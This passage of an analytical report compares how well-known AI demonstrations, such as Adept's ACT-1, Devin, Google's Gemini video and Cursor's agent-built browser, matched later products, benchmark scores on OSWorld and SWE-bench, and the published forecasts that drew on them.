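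Adept was fairly open about its demonstrations. It headed the videos "Capability preview", disclosed that it had sped them up, and wrote that ACT-1 didn't know how to do everything. But it gave no success rate, and outsiders could not obtain one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1* noted at the time that Adept had disclosed no technical details beyond calling the model a large transformer trained to use digital tools.

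OSWorld, a later set of 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, provides the missing success rates, though for other agents. Its tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, are roughly as small as the jobs in Adept's videos, and the median one takes a person about two minutes. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% a year later. People score about 72%, according to gentic.news. In August 2026 the best single model, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0% on Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, and an agent from Intelligence Indeed that could also write code had reached 90.2%.

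The jump during 2025 is slightly smaller than it looks. The system that scored 72.6% made ten attempts at each task and automatically chose one, while a version that made a single attempt scored 66.0%. This method is legitimate if the system does the choosing, but it multiplies the computing required. The 24.5% and the later scores also come from slightly different tests, because in July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 faults. However, the maintainers run the verified tests themselves under consistent settings, as Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) explains, so these scores are more independent than most published figures for coding agents.

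Agents passed 50% on the corrected test by July 2025, 34 months after Adept's videos, and a single model passed 80% in April 2026, after 43 months. Going by these dates, browser work of the kind ACT-1 performed took about twice as long to become dependable as the coding work in Devin's videos.

Two later studies suggest that OSWorld scores are roughly right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the checker rejected a valid answer or the task was broken. If OSWorld has the same error rate, a score of 83% should be about three points higher. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into some 2,800 intermediate goals. Claude Opus 5 met 75.7% of those goals, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld itself. The difference may arise because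 OSWorld's final check misses some mistakes along the way, or because agents sometimes reach the right result without taking the expected steps.

Task length requires a much larger correction. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times longer than in the original. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older test but completed only 20.6% of these workflows. It handled the buttons and menus well enough, but failed because it lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the work, and guessed when it should have asked.

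According to Steel.dev, which tracks such results, the best full-completion rate had risen to 32.0% by late November 2026. Meta reported that figure for its own Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks. Headline scores on this benchmark run as high as 77.9% because they give credit for partly finished work. The full-completion rates matter more to someone who needs a whole task done, such as filing an expense claim.

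Agents can now do the individual jobs shown in Adept's videos, but Adept's larger predictions have not come true, at least on the schedule it implied. Adept expected people to do most of their computing through natural language within a few years, and said existing interfaces would "soon seem as archaic as landline phones do to smartphone users". Four years later, products are moving that way. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model filling in forms and updating customer records, much as ACT-1 did in Salesforce. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that OpenAI promoted the model's use of a computer as a main attraction.

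Adept's founders and most of its team joined Amazon in June 2024, according to VIPS's *Adept ACT-1*, which also says that ACT-1 directly influenced the computer-use products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If so, the demonstration mattered partly because it gave competitors an idea, but confirming that influence would require testimony from their engineers.

### An edited video and a delayed assistant

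In Google's Gemini video, a person draws a duck, performs a coin trick and plays rock, paper, scissors while a voice comments in real time. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog by a creative director at the company, shows the prompts behind some of the scenes. For rock, paper, scissors, Google gave the model an image combining three hand positions and typed, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, Google first taught the model a notation for the ball's position and worked through two examples. Chen admitted that the model didn't always get this right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

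Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real". She meant that the prompts and answers were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts, with a notice saying so. But naming a game from selected photographs and a hint is much easier than following a moving hand and a voice. The answers were evidence that Gemini could reason about images, but not that it could hold a live conversation about video.

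In December 2023, Gizmodo correctly criticized the video as exaggerated, but it also wrote that users would not have real-time video and voice "anytime soon". That prediction was wrong, which is an easy mistake to make after catching a company in an exaggeration. A year later, in the same week of December 2024, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users live video and Google opened a similar service to developers. By 2026, live conversation was ordinary enough to be teaching material. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026) shows programmers how to add it to an application.

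Apple had more trouble delivering what it demonstrated. In June 2024 it showed Siri using the user's email to work out when their mother would land, and a message to find the family's lunch plans. The new Siri came out on 14 September 2026 with the personal context, screen awareness and in-app actions Apple had promised, though Apple still labels it a beta, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, reports that the work took longer than Apple had expected. Apple announced the finished version together with a collaboration on Google's Gemini models, according to Hall (2026), in *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features*.

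In *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, Christoffel (2026) was very satisfied after a month with the test version. One review from a site for Apple enthusiasts is weak evidence of how often Siri gets a request wrong. The 27-month lag is also a better measure of how long Apple took than of how long the underlying ability took to develop, since Google's chatbot could already search a user's Gmail in 2023.

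### Driverless cars

Every lag in the set is under two and a half years, but all six demonstrations came just before language models began to improve very quickly. The wait has been longer for driverless cars, where progress has been slower.

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute video of a car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. Tesla stated in the opening text that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that the car needed "no human input at all" (Carpenter 2023, *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*). But Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself, according to KSL's *Tesla video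 promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story. He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get.

The technology shown in the video was possible to build, but another company built it first, and it took years. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, four years after the video. It began taking public passengers onto freeways in November 2025, nine years after the video. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

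But that month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. So ten years after Tesla's video, a passenger could not book a driverless Waymo for a trip like the one in the video, which included a highway. Tesla owners were no better off, since the company still told them in its fine print to watch the road, according to a 2026 Fortune headline.

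Part of the difference lies in how much harm a failure does. A person can throw away a bad draft or rerun a failed program, so an agent that succeeds half the time is already worth selling. A self-driving car that handles 99 trips out of 100 still needs a human driver. If two demonstrations are equally impressive, the one where nobody will check the work, or where mistakes can't be undone, should therefore come true much later.

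Tesla's video doesn't belong in the set of six, though, and including it would make the average misleading. It is useful here because the wait was so long, so choosing it also selects on the outcome, in the opposite direction from choosing Devin.

### Direction, timing and vendor

The six demonstrations were most consistently right about the kinds of things agents would do. Companies showed agents that would use browsers, follow spoken requests, look through cameras and draw on personal data, and products now do all of these. All six cases count as successes by this measure, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

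The demonstrations gave almost no guidance on timing. The lags range from five to 27 months, and the honesty of a presentation doesn't seem to predict its lag. The public waited 25 months after Adept's demonstration, though Adept called its videos a preview and disclosed that they were sped up, but only 12 months after Google's, which made still photographs look like live video.

The demonstrations were also not much help in predicting which company would succeed. For four of the six abilities, someone other than the original maker was first to offer a usable product. The exceptions are Google, which arrived alongside OpenAI, and Apple, which needed Google's models. Both are rich enough to survive an embarrassing launch and keep working, whereas a start-up may have only one attempt. Six cases are too few to establish that size is the reason, but they are a good reason to forecast whether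 a product will exist separately from whether a particular company will sell it.

These results depend on a list made by hand in 2026, and the rule removes only some of the selection bias. Only famous demonstrations made the list, and later success helps keep a demonstration famous. The verdict also depends on how broadly one describes each ability. Auto-GPT succeeded if the ability is "an assistant that carries out several steps on its own", but it remains unproven if the ability is "an agent that can run a business". Humane's video came true as a wearable that answers questions but failed as a replacement for the phone.

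The more serious problem is that most AI abilities improved a great deal in these years, whether or not anyone had demonstrated them. Suppose that 90% of the tasks someone might have named in 2023 had become possible by late 2026. Then there would be a 53% chance that six tasks chosen at random from that list had all become possible. To show that the disputed demonstrations were informative, one would have to compare them with a list, made in advance, of abilities that companies had not demonstrated, and find that the demonstrated abilities arrived sooner or more often.

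The available scores allow a rough comparison with abilities that were not demonstrated. None of the six demonstrations involved advanced mathematics or hacking. In the year after late 2024, according to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 41%, and the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, rose from 35% to 82%. The best score for computer use, which Adept had been advertising since 2022, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the same period. That is about as fast as hacking, so the scores don't clearly show that the advertised ability had an advantage.

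## How did forecasters use the demonstrations, and how wrong were they?

Only a handful of recorded forecasts about coding agents openly drew on the Devin videos, and most of those were remarks on blogs and forums. They often predicted correctly that agents would improve but misjudged how soon. The more careful forecasts of 2024 and 2025 relied on benchmark scores. These were also wrong, more often too low than too high, but a statistical model that used no demonstrations made several of the same mistakes.

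### Launch week

In *Introducing Devin* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, assumed by default that all demonstrations are "supremely cherry-picked". He made an exception for this one because people who had used Devin vouched for it. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, found it very impressive in practice. The developer Mckay Wrigley had shown himself using it for half an hour, and a Bloomberg journalist had also tried it. Mowshowitz concluded that Devin was "clearly a big step up".

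These witnesses were less independent than they looked. Cognition chose who could try Devin, and a commenter noted that Collison had invested in Cognition. Mowshowitz himself warned that Wrigley was enthusiastic about everything.

Mowshowitz then confused two of Cognition's claims. He wrote that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork "13.8% of the time?!", but as another commenter pointed out, that percentage was Devin's score on SWE-bench, which had nothing to do with Upwork. Cognition had put the freelance job and the score side by side in its announcement, so the mistake is easy to understand, but it made Devin look far more useful than anyone had shown it to be. Even the much better agents of October 2025 completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the test described earlier.

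The mistake spread to at least one other forum, where a reader repeated the claim that Devin completed 13.8% of real coding tasks on Upwork. The reader, who had been hoping that fully autonomous agents were still a few years away, asked what to email to members of the European Parliament about it.

Mowshowitz's own forecast didn't depend much on the error. Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company, had written that automating software engineering was at least three to five years off. Mowshowitz agreed, because he thought writing maintainable code and building larger projects were very different from finishing small jobs. He also expected agents to get much better once GPT-5 and similar models came out, which they did.

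The forecast of at least three to five years has not been proven wrong so far. Its earliest date is March 2027, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still found no model that met its standard for an employee. But because the forecast gives only a minimum, it can fail only if automation comes early, and it would still be correct if automation took another twenty years.

Some of his readers made bolder predictions. One had bet a friend, at even odds, that somebody would build an agent scoring 80% on SWE-bench within six months. This reader guessed that Devin was prompts and scaffolding around GPT-4 or a similar model, which is correct as far as anyone outside Cognition can tell. Either way, the reader thought people should expect large jumps in coding ability very soon.

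Six months later the best agents resolved about 20% of the full SWE-bench. The reader paid and said the benchmark was so broken that the bet had probably been impossible to win. Another commenter had raised the same objection earlier, because some tests pass only if the code uses a particular function name that isn't in the issue.

Another commenter fitted a curve to past SWE-bench scores and model release dates. It projected a score of 80% by November 2025, a result the commenter called "very naive". Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that month. The match is partly luck, because the curve was fitted to scores on the original benchmark and Opus 4.5 was tested on the easier, human-checked version. Still, the curve was far more accurate than the bet.

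One of the more optimistic forecasts was a reader's prediction in Slashdot's *Cognition Emerges From Stealth To Launch AI Software Engineer 'Devin'* (2024) that agents would handle 99% of Jira tickets (the entries in which many companies record programming work) "in a year or two". Two years later, agents were still far short of that. By Cognition's own count, customers merged 67% of Devin's proposed changes in late 2025, and they had chosen which tasks to give it.

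### What the prediction markets did with the score

Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, already had a market called *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* when Cognition announced Devin. The record at the time was 1.96%. The market's creator first objected that Cognition had tested Devin only on a subset made up of pull requests. After another user replied that the whole benchmark consists of pull requests paired with issues, the creator promised to settle the 4% and 8% thresholds after a few days, "just to make sure its all legit". The site settled both, though perhaps not until a trader asked again months later.

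Traders had a similar argument in *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, a companion market for systems told which files to edit. One trader defended Cognition's use of a random quarter of the benchmark, since the benchmark's creators had tested GPT-4 the same way. The trader could understand waiting for an independent check but thought it might never come, because the test was so expensive to run. But three weeks after Devin's launch, the Princeton group published a nearly equal score from an agent anyone could download.

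In both discussions, the traders argued about the score and ignored the videos, which made sense because their bets would pay out on SWE-bench results. For the same reason, we can't tell from the prices in these markets whether the videos convinced anybody.

On 24 March 2024, twelve days after Devin's launch, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) opened on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. It asked for the best score before 2025, which turned out to be 29.4%, about twice Devin's. The closing median of 25 forecasters was close, at 30.9%, but by late December they could look up the leading agent's score. The closing figures don't include a median from the question's first days, which would show what people expected soon after the launch.

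Metaculus users later forecast dates for the human-checked subset, and their dates were too early. Nine people answered *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), which opened that August, and their median forecast was July 2025. GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August 2025 and other models passed 75% in the autumn, so the forecast was off by a few months at most. Thirteen people answered *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), and their median forecast was September 2025, but the leading models still scored only about 81% the following February.

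### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The largest set of dated forecasts comes from the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public. Around the start of 2025, it surveyed 421 people about where several AI measurements would stand at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If overstated demonstrations misled anyone into expecting too much, these respondents would be likely examples.

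In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a purely statistical method to make predictions for almost the same date. They began with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen roughly linearly, so a model released at time *t* should have a rating of about *R* = *a* + *bt*. They then related ratings to benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, *S* = 1/(1 + e^−(*c* + *dR*)). On this curve, scores rise slowly at first, speed up in the middle and level off near 100%, even though ratings improve at a constant rate.

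To check the method, the forecasters took 38 older models, fitted the curves to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the later ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points. They made two forecasts for coding and hacking. The lower one assumed a simple scaffold like their own, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified issues. The higher one also used the best public results, including 62.2% for an agent known to run the same model.

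The table compares both sets of forecasts with the outcomes Epoch AI reported. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches a human expert's result.

| Measure | Value when forecast | Survey median | Trend forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3 | 88% | 54% with a simple scaffold, 87% with the best | 80.9% |
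| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 55% with a simple scaffold, 66% with the best | 82% |
| RE-Bench | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after OpenAI announced o3 | 40% | None | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | None | $30.4 billion |

The respondents' forecasts were too high only on SWE-bench Verified, the measure closest to what Devin advertised. Coding demonstrations may not explain the error, since the trend forecast, which used no videos, was too high by nearly the same amount. In Epoch AI's summary, the respondents' own reasons were also about the benchmark. Some thought its problems suited models that reason at length. Others noted that AI companies worked hard to raise this score, or that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part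 of the curve.

The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is also lower than the forecasters may have assumed. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, and in its own tests, 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. To reach the forecast of 88%, a model would therefore have to solve almost every valid problem. In February 2025, ten members of a Harvard student group were even more optimistic. Their median in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) was 94.2%, and three-quarters of their combined probability was above 90%. On a separate Metaculus question with the same wording, five forecasters had a median of 79.8%, within about a point of the outcome. A later estimate on Metaculus was 81.8%.

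Traders in Manifold's market *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* also bet too high. At one point their bets implied an expected score of 85.4% and a roughly 61% chance of a score of 85% or more.

Respondents underestimated both hacking scores and revenue, and these errors were much larger. Many thought that Cybench was too hard for fast progress, or that companies wouldn't want to advertise a model's skill at hacking. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold from its actual level at the end of 2024. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They judged their uncertainty about coding fairly well, since their ranges contained the true SWE-bench Verified score 87% of the time. They were badly overconfident about revenue, which fell within their ranges only 58% of the time.

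Except for the best-scaffold forecast for coding, the trend method's forecasts were also too low. Agents matched the human expert's score on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, about a year earlier than Pimpale and colleagues expected. They forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, but Opus 4.5 resolved about 74% with the very basic mini-SWE-agent. They had warned that their method left out the new models that reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of the miss. Models also depended less on elaborate scaffolds as they improved, so the two coding forecasts erred in opposite directions.

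Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned predictions of how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%.

The pattern continued in 2026. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly all were too slow (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). For example, most members of one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst among the forecasting groups, and AI experts did better.

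Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and by less than their critics supposed. Todd estimates that a person who expected a leader's six-month promise to take six to eighteen months would have done well. That rule is about statements, not demonstrations, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. But if overstated demonstrations made forecasts more optimistic in general, the effect evidently wasn't large enough to offset forecasters' usual error of underestimating progress.

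### *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast to mention Devin is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group expected coding agents to "move towards functioning like Devin" and to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. A footnote gave Devin's price, $500 a month, as an example of what good agents cost.

The group borrowed Devin's way of working, in which an agent takes an instruction and changes the code itself, but did not treat Devin's videos as evidence of reliability. In the scenario, the agents of mid-2025 are "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and social media is full of stories about tasks they have bungled. The group explains that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, which is presumably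 where the 85% came from.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave the actual mid-2025 score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The starting point had been 72%, so agents made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more generous. It counted the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved at the end of September by making several attempts in parallel and selecting one, and judged agents only a month late and three points short of the forecast. A commenter replied that the starting score should then include parallel attempts too. On that basis, scores had risen by two points a month instead of the expected three, a third slower than forecast.

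The group's other predictions did better. Taking all its measured predictions for 2025 by category, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon almost exactly matched the trajectory implied by the group's model, but grew at only two-thirds of the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. By October 2026, Todd put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The big miss on SWE-bench Verified is thus better evidence of how little room for improvement the benchmark had left than of how fast agents were improving.

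The group also judged that its description of unreliable agents was broadly accurate, though coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it expected. So the most prominent forecasters to use Devin as a model for the future were, if anything, a little too pessimistic about reliability. They had the advantage of writing a year after Devin's launch, when Answer.AI's results were already public.

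### The sceptics

An overstated demonstration can also mislead people who recognize the exaggeration, because they may conclude that the technology won't improve.

Gergely Orosz was sceptical of Devin before anyone had analysed the Upwork video in detail. His newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, responded to the March 2024 launch with *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, in which he wondered whether Devin was "a well-choreographed show performed out of necessity". He argued that Microsoft already dominated the market for coding assistants with GitHub Copilot, so a start-up could win attention only by claiming to replace programmers altogether. He noticed that Devin failed on six of seven issues and that Cognition hadn't used it on its own website.

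Orosz was right to call the Devin of 2024 a prototype, but his forecast was weaker. He thought start-ups had to claim that AI developers would do most of the work, and that the future more likely belonged to improved versions of Copilot and similar assistants. Copilot did improve, and it became an agent. But Anthropic's Claude Code, which didn't exist when he wrote, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025, and the next year Claude translated most of Bun with one engineer supervising. By late 2025, Cognition reported that Devin had written about a third of the changes to the company's web application. Orosz had correctly identified why Cognition would exaggerate, but the company would have had the same motive whether or not agents were about to improve.

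prog.world's *Devin AI*, an article from the spring of 2024, draws its forecast directly from the exposed videos. The article accuses Cognition of trying to convince people that AI was developing faster than it really was, and predicts that programmers would not lose their work in the next few years. Its other evidence is the number of memes on social media, so it hardly represents the best sceptical thinking, but it is a clear case of somebody reasoning from a bad demonstration to a slow future. The forecast about jobs has held up so far, in that Todd finds no large effect on employment by late 2026. The article also claims that such tools can only speed up routine work and help to find and explain errors. That was a fair description of many coding assistants in 2024 and a poor one of agents two years later.

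On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that agents would be endlessly hyped that year but remain "far from reliable", except possibly in "very narrow use cases". That summer, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, he compared his prediction with one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that agents might "join the workforce" that year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and maintained that agents had not become reliable.

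Marcus was mostly right about agents. At the end of 2025, the 80% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, so nobody could safely give it an afternoon's work unsupervised. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who shares some of Marcus's doubts, describes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* how ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. But Newport concedes that programming was different, since no other kind of work got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex. Programming is too large a field to count as a "very narrow" use.

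Marcus and the AI Futures Project therefore made nearly the same forecast about agents in 2025, although Marcus is a famous sceptic and the AI Futures Project is known for expecting superhuman AI within a few years. They disagreed about what unreliable agents meant for the years after. In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. Progress over the following months was evidence against that view. By Todd's figures, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The agents people could try in 2025 were unreliable, but this did not indicate how fast AI would improve.

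Benchmark scores make these sceptics look more wrong than they were, because maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass. METR reported this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. If the same share applies to the best agent of November 2025, which scored 80.9%, about 40% of its first attempts were good enough to use. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit, because the agents couldn't revise their patches after hearing objections, as a human programmer could. Even so, a sceptic who said in 2024 that most agent-written fixes would still need a programmer's attention at the end of 2025 was probably right.

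### Which errors came from a demonstration?

The launch of Devin clearly caused a few of these errors, because the people who made them were writing about it. Mowshowitz could not have turned a SWE-bench score into a share of Upwork jobs without Cognition's demonstration of an Upwork job. The Slashdot reader saw an agent close one kind of ticket and expected it to close nearly all of them. The prog.world article erred in the other direction, citing Cognition's exaggeration as a sign that AI itself was moving slowly.

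The six-month bet is harder to attribute to the demonstration video. The reader was commenting on Devin, but the bet was about a benchmark on which Devin had just raised the previous score of 1.96% to 13.86%. Someone who had never seen a video might have made the same bet because of that jump. Cognition's announcement would still have misled them, since most of the jump came from comparing an agent with a model that had no scaffold.

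No comparable evidence links a demonstration to the aggregate forecasts. Cognition released its videos and its score on the same day in March 2024, so any later change in opinion could have come from either. The Metaculus question opened after the launch, so it doesn't show what its forecasters thought before. The Manifold market was already open, but the score alone gave traders reason to react. By the time the AI Digest ran its survey, better agents had been coming out for nine months.

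The problem is wider than Devin. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well its methods work, and too little independent testing of its influential models. While researchers can't tell which methods work, they can't isolate the effect of one video. They could measure the videos' effect with an experiment that shows them to half of a group of forecasters, gives everyone the same benchmark scores, and compares the two halves' predictions a year or two later.

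The closest thing to such an experiment happened by accident while the AI Digest's survey was open. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which the public couldn't yet use, and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. OpenAI's claim led a large group of forecasters to raise their predictions slightly too far, but they ended up closer to the truth than before.

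OpenAI's figure was somewhat high, since the best score Epoch AI later recorded for o3 was 18.7%. It still helped forecasters, because even the lower score was many times the previous record. But OpenAI's figure was a score on a difficult test with known answers, and a video of one successful job doesn't necessarily help forecasters in the same way.

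## What did the disputed browser demonstration of January 2026 show?

In January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser. Like Cognition, Cursor implied more than it had shown. But it had published the browser's source code, so outsiders could check the claim. Within two days a developer reported that the code did not compile. Three days later another developer had it running, and before the end of the month the developer who had reported the problem built a smaller browser with a single agent.

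### The announcement and the failed builds

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Cursor published on 14 January, describes an attempt at "building a web browser from scratch". Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, wrote that hundreds of agents had run for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. In his first set-up, all agents were equal and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for access to the file. Lin then gave the agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and wrote tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

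Lin showed a short video of the browser and remarked that building one is extremely difficult, but he did not write that it worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further, writing on X that it "kind of works". His post had over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* made the strongest claim of the three, that the swarm "delivers a working browser".

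On 16 January the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the code (turn it into a program a computer can run) failed with 34 errors. The developer then tried each of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code), and none compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied no build instructions and had not identified a working version. In embedding-shapes' view, a browser experiment should at least compile and display a very simple web page.

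The critic also suspected that the browser had never compiled at all, which went too far. According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison's (2026) interview about the browser, the project had nearly 30,000 commits. If most of them came from the one week-long run, 100 commits cover only about half an hour of it. Lin told Willison that he had let the agents introduce small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have left them waiting for one another, and that the errors were usually gone after a few more commits. That explains why the code might be broken at any given moment, but Cursor could still have picked out a version that ran before inviting millions of people to look.

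The code was also closer to working than one might expect from its 34 errors. On the forum Hacker News, one commenter linked to a developer who had got the browser running after about two hours of repairs, though some pages took a minute to load. Later that day Cursor's newest version of the code compiled. The critic, who posts on the forum as embedding-shape, noticed that the names attached to the latest commits kept changing and suspected that people had patched the code by hand. Lin said he had merged a more recent snapshot of the system's work.

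By 19 January Cursor had added build instructions, and Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, followed them. His post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), named after Lin's, shows the result. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had no styling and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He still found the browser very impressive.

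### How much was new, and how much did people do?

Truell had written that the rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into an image, was "from-scratch". He listed six components, and at least three relied on existing software. The HTML parser came from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. The open-source library HarfBuzz shaped the text, and another, Taffy, handled two of the main page layout methods. The project had its own engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but that engine started from a parser Lin had written earlier as a personal project.

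Some commenters concluded that the agents had only put a wrapper around Servo. Willison's screenshots are evidence against this, since a wrapped engine would not have made such basic mistakes. Gregory Terzian's criticism is further evidence, because he helps maintain Servo. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and its design "uniquely bad", which he would be unlikely to say about his own engine.

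Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. One agent had added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to use while other agents were still working on the new one. A human programmer might well do the same, but it means "from scratch" described Cursor's goal better than the result.

The reported line counts also varied. Lin gave over a million, Truell more than three million, and Cursor's chief operating officer later said 1.3 million. Buntz found 3.16 million lines in the public code, including other people's libraries, test material and the agents' notes. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) puts the project at about 110 years of one developer's work. If that estimate is based on the same three million lines, it is probably much too high for what the agents wrote. The firm, which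 sells code analysis, also scored the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees. It expects a typical change to take about four times as long as in well-built software.

Cursor's claim of autonomy holds up better. Fortune's headline said the agents had worked "with no human help", and Lin told Willison that once a run began, he could stop it but not steer it. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak. But the week-long run built on earlier work. Lin had begun the browser in November as a personal experiment with single agents, and the later research project lasted about three weeks. In his follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin credits the long run with "the vast majority of the commits", so some came from other runs or from people. He also wrote the instructions and designed the system that kept the agents working.

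The corrections didn't reach everyone. Goldman's Fortune article, published a week after the critic's post, described the browser as buggy and incomplete but did not mention that the published code had failed to compile. In April, Cursor's chief operating officer still told a conference audience that agents had built a browser "from scratch", although he admitted it had a lot of bugs.

### One agent instead of two thousand

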